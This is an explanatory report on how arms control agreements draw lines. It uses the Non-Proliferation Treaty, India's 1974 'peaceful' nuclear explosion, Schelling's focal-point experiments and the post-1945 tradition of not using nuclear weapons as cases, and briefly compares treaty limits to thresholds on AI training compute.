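# Focal points, bright lines and salami tactics in arms control definitions

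## What a line in an arms control agreement has to do

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Each one needs a line between what is permitted and what is forbidden. Some of these lines have lasted for decades between hostile governments, and others gave way in the first year of a war. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that lines hold when they separate one kind of thing from another, as "no nuclear weapons" does, because both sides can see such a line and neither can cross it by just a little. When a limit is a point on a continuous scale, states are tempted to take a small step past it, and then another.

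The best-known line of all is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Nearly every state has signed it; L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* lists India, Israel and Pakistan as the notable exceptions. Under Article II, in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IV leaves them an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. So a state can run reactors, process uranium and train weapons-grade physicists without breaking Article II, provided it accepts international inspection of its nuclear material. (How near to a finished bomb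 it may come is less clear, since the treaty has no definition of "manufacture".)

### Why the line runs at the explosive device

Physics is part of the reason for choosing this object. Certain types of uranium and plutonium atoms split when hit by a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If enough of the material is close together, the process sustains itself as a nuclear chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the reaction steady with rods that absorb neutrons, while in a bomb it multiplies for an instant until the device blows itself apart. Engineers express the energy a bomb releases, called its yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.

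Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that splits easily. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the usual share as 0.7 per cent in natural ore, 3 to 5 per cent in the fuel of most power reactors, and around 90 per cent in weapons. A practical weapon needs at least about 50 per cent. No physical change marks the point where fuel becomes bomb material. For each kilogram of product, going from 0.7 to 13.5 per cent takes as much work as going from 13.5 to 90. A state that has made moderately enriched uranium for civilian use has therefore already done much of the enrichment work for a bomb.

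A treaty could have set a limit somewhere on that scale. Article II instead draws the line at the explosive device, which differs from a reactor in what it does. That line is slightly blurred, because laboratories can run experiments that sustain a chain reaction for only a few generations of fission. These experiments became a difficulty for test bans, but they are a minor one for a treaty about who may own bombs.

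The harder choice concerned explosives that were supposedly not weapons. In the late 1950s, Edward Teller and his colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory began promoting nuclear explosions as a way to dredge ports, dig canals and extract natural resources. Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, traces the idea partly to the laboratory's wish to prevent a ban on nuclear testing. Other American officials objected that a civil engineering project would be a convenient pretext for building and testing a bomb, but for years they lost the argument.

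By 1967 this worry had influenced the treaty text. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which American embassies took to governments around the world, explained that the ban covered all nuclear explosive devices because their technology was "essentially indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons" and because anyone could easily adapt them for use as weapons. If two objects are physically the same, a rule that allows one and forbids the other depends on what the owner says about them. By contrast, the Latin American states that wrote the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature the same year, prohibited nuclear weapons rather than nuclear devices.

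The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred states without nuclear weapons from building their own devices for peaceful explosions. In compensation, Article V promised them a share of any benefits from such explosions, with the existing nuclear powers supplying the devices. India's negotiators called this kind of arrangement "atomic apartheid", and Brazil also refused a treaty that would stop it from developing the devices itself.

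### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground and described it as a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not signed the NPT, so Article II did not apply to it, but two older promises did. Canada had supplied CIRUS, the research reactor that produced the plutonium, on the condition that India use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). The United States had provided heavy water for the reactor under a similar pledge from 1956.

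The governments involved had agreed to these words but had known for years that they read them differently. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Canada learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device, and India insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives. In 1970 American officials told India in writing that they would not count any explosive as a peaceful use, but India did not accept this. On the day of the test, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable from the deputy head of the American embassy in New Delhi, reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear plans and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." The officials had spoken openly of studying peaceful explosives.

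At least one Indian official rejected the distinction between peaceful and military explosives. *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence institute IDSA, cites an advisory note of April 1968 by M. A. Husain, who had represented India in the treaty negotiations. Husain thought the attempt to separate the two was "scientifically untenable". A committee of senior officials overrode him within a week and kept to the public position. Barletta found a related pattern in India, Brazil, Australia and South Africa, where people who wanted a bomb and people who opposed one could work on the same programme, because the idea of a peaceful explosive let each group believe something different about the programme's purpose.

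The response to the test was mild. Three days later, the American delegate at the Geneva disarmament conference read out what he called "a very brief statement", which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces. It repeated that the United States opposed proliferation and did not accuse India of any breach. Kissinger (1974), then secretary of state, had already cabled that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction". His stated reasons were that protest would antagonise India for no benefit, since the test must belong to a long-term programme, and would hardly affect other countries. He might well have said the same about a plain violation, so loose wording does not fully explain the mild response. Still, the wording left Canada and the United States with a dispute about the meaning of "peaceful", which is a weak basis for punishing anyone. The supplier countries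 later reacted more firmly, and avoided the question of purpose, by coordinating the conditions on which they would export nuclear equipment at all.

If India had been a party to the NPT, the same explosion would have broken Article II whatever India called it, which is the advantage of naming the object. A better-drawn line might still not have stopped the test, because a state can decline to sign. The papers in the IDSA study suggest that India had decided against the treaty before the final draft existed, and that keeping open the option of a weapon was a major reason.

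### Kind, amount and purpose

Negotiators can draw a line in broadly three ways: by kind, by a point on a scale, or by purpose. The NPT uses all three. Article II draws its line by kind, since a thing either is a nuclear explosive device or it isn't. Bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions work the same way. The treaty also uses a date to sort states into two classes, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. That date included China, which first tested in 1964, and would have excluded India. More familiar limits on a scale cap the number of missiles or warheads, as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did. Article IV depends on purpose, since it protects nuclear energy for peaceful ends and somebody has to judge what the ends are.

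In this report, a categorical line is a limit that separates kinds of things or acts, and a numerical threshold is a limit at a point on a continuous scale.

Lines drawn by purpose have a better record than India's test suggests. A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on a laser's power or any other technical feature. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) count the protocol as a success so far. They see an advantage in its wording because the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. They also find that arms control works most often for weapons that armies do not value very much, so it is hard to say how much the wording contributed to the protocol's success. Nuclear explosives are among the most highly valued weapons, so they would probably be harder to control under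 any wording.

People often use "bright line" as though it meant the same as "categorical line". It doesn't. A line is bright if all parties can tell, in almost every case, which side an act falls on, and this has no necessary connection with whether the line is a category or a number:

- "No nuclear explosion" is categorical and, apart from the very smallest experiments, bright.
- The date of 1 January 1967 is a number and is extremely bright. Nobody has to wonder whether a test in 1974 came before it.
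- "No AI" in weapons would be categorical and dim. Lamberth and Scharre point out that it lacks the clarity of a ban on all gas, because people disagree about which technologies count as AI.
- The American–Soviet limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests was a number, and dim near the limit, because each side had to estimate the other's yields from a distance.

### The jobs of a line

States have to agree to a line and understand it in the same way. They have to keep to it even when they would gain by crossing it, and they need some way of checking that others are keeping to it too. If a state does cross it, the line has to give the others grounds for a response that third parties will accept.

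These jobs can conflict, as the cut-off date in the NPT shows. The date is easy to understand and needs almost no checking, but it made agreement much harder because it wrote a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states into the text. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), and India gave discrimination as its reason for staying out. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly voted for the draft by 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's.

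Article II, by contrast, justifies a response well but is hard to check. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the binding promise not to proliferate as a solid basis for coercive action against a state that disregards it. But a government that builds a bomb in secret will not show it to inspectors, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of uranium and plutonium instead. For two decades the agency concentrated on material and plants that states had declared. In 1991 its inspectors uncovered the full extent of a secret effort by Iraq, a party to the treaty, to make material for weapons. The agency then spent much of the 1990s acquiring the means to look for what states had not declared.

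Inspectors often monitor something other than what the treaty bans. Several Cold War agreements limited whole classes of missile because missiles are easier to observe than the nuclear warheads on them, which were the real concern. A categorical ban can therefore depend on a great deal of measurement.

It is hard to measure how well Article II has held under pressure. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2008 the National Security Archive counted only five more countries that had built them since around the time the treaty opened for signature: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Three of the five never signed, South Africa gave its weapons up, and North Korea left the treaty. Scholars disagree about how much of this apparently strong record to credit to the treaty, and Etel Solingen gives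 more weight to the domestic political survival of governments. A state can also come close to the line without crossing it. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", with everything in place to make weapons material, then withdraw, which requires three months' notice, and build a bomb openly.

The same choices arise for artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is a continuous scale, like enrichment, so any limit on it is a numerical threshold. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Membership in this category changes whenever someone builds a better model. Compliance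 may also be harder to check than in the nuclear case because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, if a permitted and a forbidden system differ only in their software, a state could update it after the inspectors leave.

Schelling's thesis that categorical lines hold better than numerical thresholds is mainly about two of the jobs, getting states to understand a line in the same way and getting them to keep to it under pressure. A categorical line could do both well, yet states might refuse to sign it or be unable to check it. A category that everyone could see but that collapsed anyway would count against the thesis, as would a number with nothing special about it that lasted.

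## Focal points: how adversaries settle on the same limit

Two governments at war may both want some limit on the fighting but be unable to negotiate one. An offer to talk can look like weakness, and each side may doubt that the other would keep an agreement. Each then has to guess which limit the other will observe.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, approached this through a cooperative problem. A couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't just work out where his wife would go if left to herself, because she is trying to go wherever he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

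A focal point is an outcome that parties expect each other to choose, even without explicit agreement, because it is salient. An outcome is salient when it stands out from the alternatives in a way that each party expects the others to notice.

### Guessing alike

Schelling tried a set of puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of people. Each person had to give the same answer as a partner, or as everyone else, without communicating. Any answer was correct if enough people gave it.

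| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Tick one square in a grid of sixteen | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Choose a place to meet in New York | Grand Central Station, at the information booth | More than half |

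Nearly everyone also chose noon as the time to meet in New York. Respondents may have chosen the station because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. That would fit the theory, in which salience depends on who the people are and what they know about each other.

A focal point also depends on uniqueness. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

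### When the two sides want different limits

Adversaries usually care which answer wins, so Schelling changed the payoffs to give the players different preferences. If both said heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both said tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If their answers differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players still chose heads. Most B players chose the option with the smaller prize for them because they expected A to expect them to choose heads.

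He judged this substantially better than chance, which is a little generous. Pairing his A and B players at random would produce a match about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. His counts for the version without rivalry imply a match rate of about 75 per cent, so rivalry had already reduced coordination somewhat in the original data.

Other puzzles held up better. In one, three players labelled A, B and C each wrote down an order for the three letters. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Most chose alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 C players, who would get the least from it. A random trio would agree a little over half the time, compared with one time in 36 if everyone wrote a random order.

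In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders each had a map and had to choose a line to send their troops to. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would fight, which both wanted to avoid. Of the 22 players on one side, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and so did a similar share on the other. Nearly all the rest drew lines that matched no one else's.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose North and South are at war and both have poison gas. Each must decide which of two limits its army will observe. North has more gas and wants to use it against troops, while South would prefer that neither side use any. North's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

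| | South observes "no gas" | South observes "gas against troops only" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **North observes "no gas"** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **North observes "gas against troops only"** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

When the choices differ, one army does something the other thought was forbidden, restraint collapses, and both get zero. When they match, neither side can gain by switching alone, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. The table has two such outcomes, and the payoffs favour neither, because swapping the names of the states and the limits gives the same game. In a third solution, each side randomises so as to leave the other indifferent. The two then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would have got by giving way.

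Let *p* be North's estimate of the probability that South will observe "no gas". North expects a payoff of 2*p* from observing it too and 3(1 − *p*) from observing the other limit. "No gas" is North's better choice once *p* exceeds three-fifths, even though North prefers the other limit. It is South's better choice if South thinks North is more than two-fifths likely to choose it. If something about "no gas" catches both sides' attention, and each knows this of the other, their estimates can pass those thresholds and then reinforce each other. Adding more limits, such as 100 or 110 gas shells a day, creates more equilibria and makes a blind guess less likely to match, but it doesn't make "no gas" less conspicuous.

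The example makes the big assumption that neither side wants to cheat once both have settled on a limit. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann saw the American–Soviet standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of that game if it is played once, so salience cannot lead the two sides to settle on it. Focal points matter only when both sides have a reason to maintain restraint, which in war is usually the prospect that the enemy will notice a breach and reply in kind.

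### Equilibria, conventions, norms and fair shares

An equilibrium is an outcome that neither side would abandon on its own, and a game can have dozens of them. A focal point is the equilibrium that both sides expect.

A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, such as driving on the left. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden traces much of the modern theory to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Conventions need a history, whereas two strangers can find a focal point at the first attempt. Still, each can produce the other. A past solution, for example, stands out when the problem returns. In their 2020 review of the laboratory work, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng find it unclear which comes first.

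A norm adds the belief that people ought to comply. Nobody thinks it wrong to say tails.

Fairness is the hardest of these to separate from salience, because equal shares are both fair and conspicuous. One of Schelling's puzzles separates the two. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a tax of $25 without discussing it. Twelve of 16 players chose shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players split the tax equally instead. The details were, if anything, relevant to a fair division, but they made the income figures less conspicuous, so the cruder rule of equal shares was the only one still easy to see.

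### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling's main military example was the absence of gas from the battlefields of the Second World War, which he regarded as a largely tacit agreement.

1. Each side can only conjecture which rule the other would propose.
2. A rule that allows some gas has to settle how much, where and in what circumstances. It might allow gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, only in shells or only after a warning.
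3. Several of these rules make sense, and some might have been more even-handed than a total ban. But a state that picks one has little reason to think that its enemy has picked the same one.
4. A failed first attempt may also be the last. An army that uses gas under a rule the enemy does not recognise has, as far as the enemy can tell, simply used gas, and the chance of any limit may be gone.
5. "No gas" leaves none of these details to settle, so it is almost the only rule on which both sides could converge.

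He concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". The same reasoning applies to concessions. A bargainer who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly stop there and ask, "If not here, where?" But one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep sliding.

The argument explains why a partial limit on gas would have been hard to find, but not why the belligerents wanted a limit at all. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason, and Schelling more or less accepted this. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, he pointed out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons in war and that all the European participants had signed it. In his view, the protocol only supplied "an agreement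 that both sides could keep if they chose to", and they chose to because of the threat of gas in return.

### How a treaty makes a focal point

Supplying an agreement can still matter a lot. The couple in the department store have no problem if the management has put up a sign telling separated customers to meet at the information booth. The sign works because both have seen it, even though it has no authority over them and another spot might be nearer.

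Schelling tested something similar with a dispute over $16 that one player had lost and another had found. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. The players had to write down their claims separately, and all 15 followed the suggestion.

Even a remark from one side can create a focal point. If one of two parachutists says before the flight that he would head for the highest hill, they will probably both go there after an accident, even if one of them hates climbing. It helps that nobody has named a different hill, since rival proposals would make the meeting place ambiguous again.

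Russell Cooper and colleagues found the same effect in a 1993 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe. Two players preferred different outcomes, each worth 600 points to the player who favoured it and 200 to the other, and both got nothing if they failed to coordinate. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message, they reached it 96 per cent of the time.

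A treaty is a much more elaborate sign, because negotiators can settle details in peacetime that enemies could never guess in the middle of a war. The Red Cross conventions, for example, specified how to mark a hospital roof, which no army could have inferred from its enemy's behaviour. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling compares such texts to the standard contracts for buying a house, which save time by leaving less to negotiate. Even states that have not signed a treaty can use it. He describes a case in which the United States had no legal obligation under a convention but needed an understanding with its enemies quickly, and could either accept the existing text or have no understanding at all.

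This weakens the case against numerical thresholds, at least for written agreements. Nobody would have thought of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 as a natural boundary, yet everyone could point to it once it was in the text. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960, Schelling argued that parties to a written agreement can rely on its wording even if they remain suspicious of each other's motives. Without that wording, each side must grasp what the other is trying to do, and the limits have to be simple. He thought a tacit halt to all nuclear tests would be more likely to last than one in which each side chose which sizes and locations of test to give up. He doubted that a document would add much to the tacit restraint on using nuclear weapons in limited wars, where a simple limit already existed.

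### Focal points in the laboratory

Schelling's samples were small and informal, and his theory needs evidence more than most, because he held that pure deduction could not tell players which outcome to expect. The modern experiments began with *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), which developed a way to separate what people like from what they expect of others. Participants first picked any item from a set, then guessed what somebody else had picked. An item has primary salience if many people pick it for its own sake, and secondary salience if people pick it because they expect others to. According to Isoni and colleagues, later researchers have widely replicated the basic result that people find focal points easily when they have no conflict of interest.

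An option that differs in kind from the others does not always become a focal point. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid students $5 if they matched a partner's choice from three names. Given two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin. Given Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, they split almost evenly, with 38 per cent choosing Shanghai. Students could still see the difference, since 92 per cent of another group chose Shanghai when paid to match on the item that was unlike the rest. The famous names seem to have stopped people from thinking about categories. A categorical line may likewise fail to attract attention if the alternatives are well known.

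Conflicting interests weaken focal points more. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked students to choose X or Y and offered payment only if they matched their partner's choice. They told players that they could win real money and would never learn who their partner was (*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*). When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so random pairs would match 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then offered one player slightly more for matching on X and the other slightly more for matching on Y.

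| Payments for a match | Random pairs that would match |
| --- | --- |
| $5 and $5 | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

A difference of ten cents between the two players' prizes pushed coordination below the 50 per cent that coin tosses would give. The players who would have gained more from X were less likely to choose it than their partners, as if each side were giving way to the other. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose the option that gave them the bigger prize. The researchers suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead about what a partner will do, instead of looking for the option that both would recognise.

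*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015), by Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen, reports an experiment in which the largest payments were thirty times the smallest. Higher stakes made players more likely to choose the salient option when the players' payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

Focal points work somewhat better when the task looks more like bargaining than these very bare games do. In a 2013 experiment by Isoni and others, two players saw a grid with valuable discs on it and a base for each player. Each claimed discs without seeing the other's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. The obvious rule was to take the disc nearest one's own base. With discs worth 6 and 5, players earned 65 per cent of the available money when they could use that rule and 49 per cent when the layout gave no such clue. With discs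 worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37 and 35 per cent, so the clue barely helped.

### States with unequal stakes

Most arms control limits burden one side more than the other, so the laboratory results count against any simple version of Schelling's theory. A limit's salience is most helpful for reaching agreement when the parties are nearly indifferent among the alternatives, which is seldom true of states.

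Open negotiation did not restore the focal point's power in a 2014 experiment that Isoni and colleagues review. Players had 90 seconds in which they could see each other's claims and revise their own. They first made sure that all the money was claimed, then made the shares as equal as they could. The position of the discs influenced who got the larger share, but only when an equal division was impossible. This effect was weaker than Schelling had expected. He thought such clues would carry over strongly from silent bargaining to talks.

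Coordination seems to suffer more from the existence of a rival outcome that the losing side would prefer than from inequality as such. The same team designed a game in which one player would earn more than the other wherever they matched. Pairs coordinated better in it than when each player had a different favourite, even with shares as uneven as 17 and 4. A disadvantaged state may therefore accept a lopsided limit more readily if no other workable limit would suit it better. Schelling's view of total bans is compatible with this. He noted that they distribute gains and losses somewhat arbitrarily, but that part of their appeal may be that circumstances dictate the terms, so neither side has to submit to the other's choice.

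Students playing once for a few dollars are a poor model of governments, but some of the differences make coordination easier for governments. States can watch each other over years, make announcements and correct a misunderstanding before it does serious damage. They also decide in groups, and Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found that pairs of people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff differences were small.

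But governments can also try to destroy a focal point they dislike. Schelling advised a bargainer facing an unfavourable one to confuse the issue by finding several definitions for every term and adding enough detail to hide the obvious answer. In his tax puzzle, a few facts about family size were enough to hide it.

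## The tradition of not using nuclear weapons

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. The nuclear powers have never joined a treaty with a general ban on using nuclear weapons in war. They have held back even in wars they were losing to enemies without such weapons. This restraint is surprising because a ten-cent difference in payoffs can disrupt coordination in laboratory experiments.

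Schelling discussed this restraint in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. By 1960 engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops and fighter aircraft to use in a local battle. Some would do less damage than a large raid with ordinary bombs. Yet governments seemed to observe a line between nuclear and conventional weapons rather than a limit on the size of the blast.

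### How small a nuclear weapon can be

The smallest nuclear warhead the United States ever deployed, the W54, weighed 51 pounds. The army had it from 1961 to 1971 on a projectile that soldiers could launch from a jeep at Soviet troop formations, according to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*. The largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-43/B, has a slightly higher yield than the W54's lowest setting, by PolitiFact's figures. Russia announced a bigger conventional bomb in 2007, and Collins (2017) reports Russia's claimed yield in *What to Know About the GBU-43/B, ‘Mother of All Bombs’*.

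| Weapon | Type | Yield in tons of TNT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W54, lowest setting | Nuclear | 10 |
| GBU-43/B | Conventional | 11 |
| W54, test of 17 July 1962 | Nuclear | 18 |
| W54, test of 7 July 1962 | Nuclear | 22 |
| Russia's largest, by its own account | Conventional | 44 |
| Hiroshima bomb | Nuclear | 15,000 |

The two American weapons were never in service at the same time, since the last version of the W54, a nuclear land mine, left service in 1989 and the GBU-43/B dates from 2003. But the overlap between conventional and nuclear destructiveness is much older if one counts whole raids. In one night in March 1945, American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries, far more than a Davy Crockett could have.

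These figures measure only blast. A nuclear explosion also gives off radiation, which at very low yields can kill people further away than the blast does. So Schelling slightly overstated when he wrote that technical characteristics no longer gave much reason to treat nuclear weapons as peculiar. Still, radiation hardly explains why the same restraint should cover a nuclear depth charge far out at sea.

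### Limits that rest on expectations

Some strategists thought that only a difference in effects could distinguish nuclear weapons from conventional ones. Schelling called this the "just-another-weapon" argument. He replied that these strategists should have analysed how enemies find limits instead of explosions.

His main comparison was with national borders. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border was much like that a hundred miles south. But if Western troops crossed the border, Soviet leaders would have no obvious place to expect them to stop, so even a shallow advance would look like the start of a much larger one. Both sides would treat the border as special because neither could point to a better line, even though nothing compelled them to.

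Schelling's argument about partial limits on gas also applies to nuclear weapons, because their size, means of delivery and targets all vary more or less continuously. Advocates of small nuclear weapons cited this variety as a reason to treat such weapons as ordinary, but Schelling thought it made any limit short of complete non-use harder to find.

Schelling suggested another of his matching games, in which several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons in as much detail as they like. He predicted that anyone who chose something complicated would match few others, if any. He reported no results, and he did not think the game could prove which limits would last in a war. The game also has two simple answers, no use and unlimited use. Salience alone does not explain why governments converged on no use, so Schelling also relied on history. He said nuclear weapons are different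 because of "a powerful tradition that they are different".

If a limit gets its authority from expectations, governments can strengthen or weaken it by how they behave. Schelling thought that an agreement to suspend nuclear tests would probably strengthen the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, and that using nuclear explosives to move earth in poor countries would weaken it. He also advised any government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons to start eroding the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons early, so that its enemy would not take the first nuclear shell as a sign that every limit was gone.

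He also warned that the first use would matter more as a precedent than for the issue the war was being fought over, just as a teacher's main problem is no longer the original quarrel once a boy pulls a knife on him. In 1960 Schelling expected that a single use would largely discredit the limit "for all time". He was less sure by the time he accepted the Nobel prize in economics. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) wrote that a second horror might have strengthened the revulsion against nuclear weapons, or that a careful strike on a military target might have made them look useful.

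### From Korea to Johnson's speech

That lecture is also his fullest account of how the line formed. He drew much of it from *Danger and Survival* (1988), a history by McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. Other records support most of the account, with some corrections.

The United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in the Korean War even after a real military disaster. The landing at Inchon succeeded in September 1950, but China's armies then entered the war, and President Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington that December. Schelling placed the first temptation to use the bomb earlier, when American and South Korean troops held only a small area around the port of Pusan. He mistakenly put Attlee's visit to plead with Truman in that period, and wrote that the success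 at Inchon then settled the matter.

The United States' decision not to use nuclear weapons in the Korean War probably owed little to any convention. It had only about 300 atomic bombs and wanted to save them for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Its allies objected to using them in Korea, and good targets were scarce. Schelling could not recall anyone in 1950 worrying about spoiling a tradition of non-use, which was then five years old. Truman also kept the option open. The historian Roger Dingman found that Truman sent complete atomic bombs to the Pacific in spring 1951.

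President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to remove the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. In February 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that the government should break down "this false distinction". According to the minutes of the same meeting, Eisenhower suggested that the Kaesong area of Korea would make a good target. In October Dulles said, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A policy paper that Eisenhower approved a few weeks later described nuclear weapons as being "as available for use as other munitions". In March 1955, during a crisis over Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

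Schelling thought these statements were mostly rhetoric, because a government does not end a taboo by announcing that it is gone. That seems right for the small wars of the 1950s, in which Eisenhower never used nuclear weapons, but it is less convincing for Europe. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that Eisenhower's plans for a war with the Soviet Union depended on using them early. Dulles's attitude is stronger evidence of the taboo, because he considered the distinction false and unwelcome but still treated the restraint as a fact he had to work around. According to Bundy, he saw the siege of the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable.

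Kennedy's government moved the other way and pressed its allies to build up conventional forces in Europe. President Johnson stated the new view in September 1964: "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He added that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". He had an electoral reason to say this, because he was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give commanders in Europe more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. Schelling was impressed that Johnson counted the years, treating the period of non-use as something that states had built up and could lose.

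In those years Schelling was less committed to the line against using nuclear weapons than his lecture suggests. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo by Schelling that Kennedy read in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. It recommended planning to use nuclear weapons to frighten Soviet leaders into settling, and treated the destruction of targets as "incidental". Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later explained that he objected because if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States twelve, until somebody decided to strike first with everything. His objection is close to Schelling's own point about limits with no natural stopping place.

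In 1966 Schelling also wrote that the issues in a coercive attack on China might be serious enough to justify breaking the tradition. Womack (2025), in *Contra Schelling*, concludes that, as far as Schelling's strategic thinking was concerned, the taboo survived by luck. This is a bit harsh, since Schelling also warned repeatedly against treating the weapons as ordinary, but he did think some purposes might justify breaking the convention.

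### Small weapons as the greater danger

By the 1970s, opponents of new nuclear weapons could object to them for doing too little damage. The neutron bomb was a small device meant to kill with radiation while sparing buildings. Its critics feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger bomb, and that this would blur what strategists called the firebreak between nuclear and conventional war. Schelling thought this argument was valid, whether or not it should have been decisive. It only delayed the weapon. President Carter put off production in 1978 and President Reagan ordered it in 1981, though Schelling mistakenly remembered the weapon as never having left the drawing board.

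Schelling saw the same reaction to a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without giving reasons, as if the objections were too obvious to mention.

Schelling's evidence from the Soviet side is more indirect. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but their government spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling called this arms control that neither side acknowledged. The Soviet Union could have had other uses for such aircraft, but the spending fits badly with what its officials said.

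### Wars that nuclear states lost

In an essay published in Ukrainian as *Кремль лякає ядерною війною* (2026), or "The Kremlin Threatens Nuclear War", Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn argue that a nuclear state can accept defeat. They cite the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, and China's 1979 war with Vietnam, from which China gained little. They also cite France's loss of Algeria, but this is a weak example because France first tested a bomb in 1960 and had no usable nuclear force before Algeria became independent in 1962.

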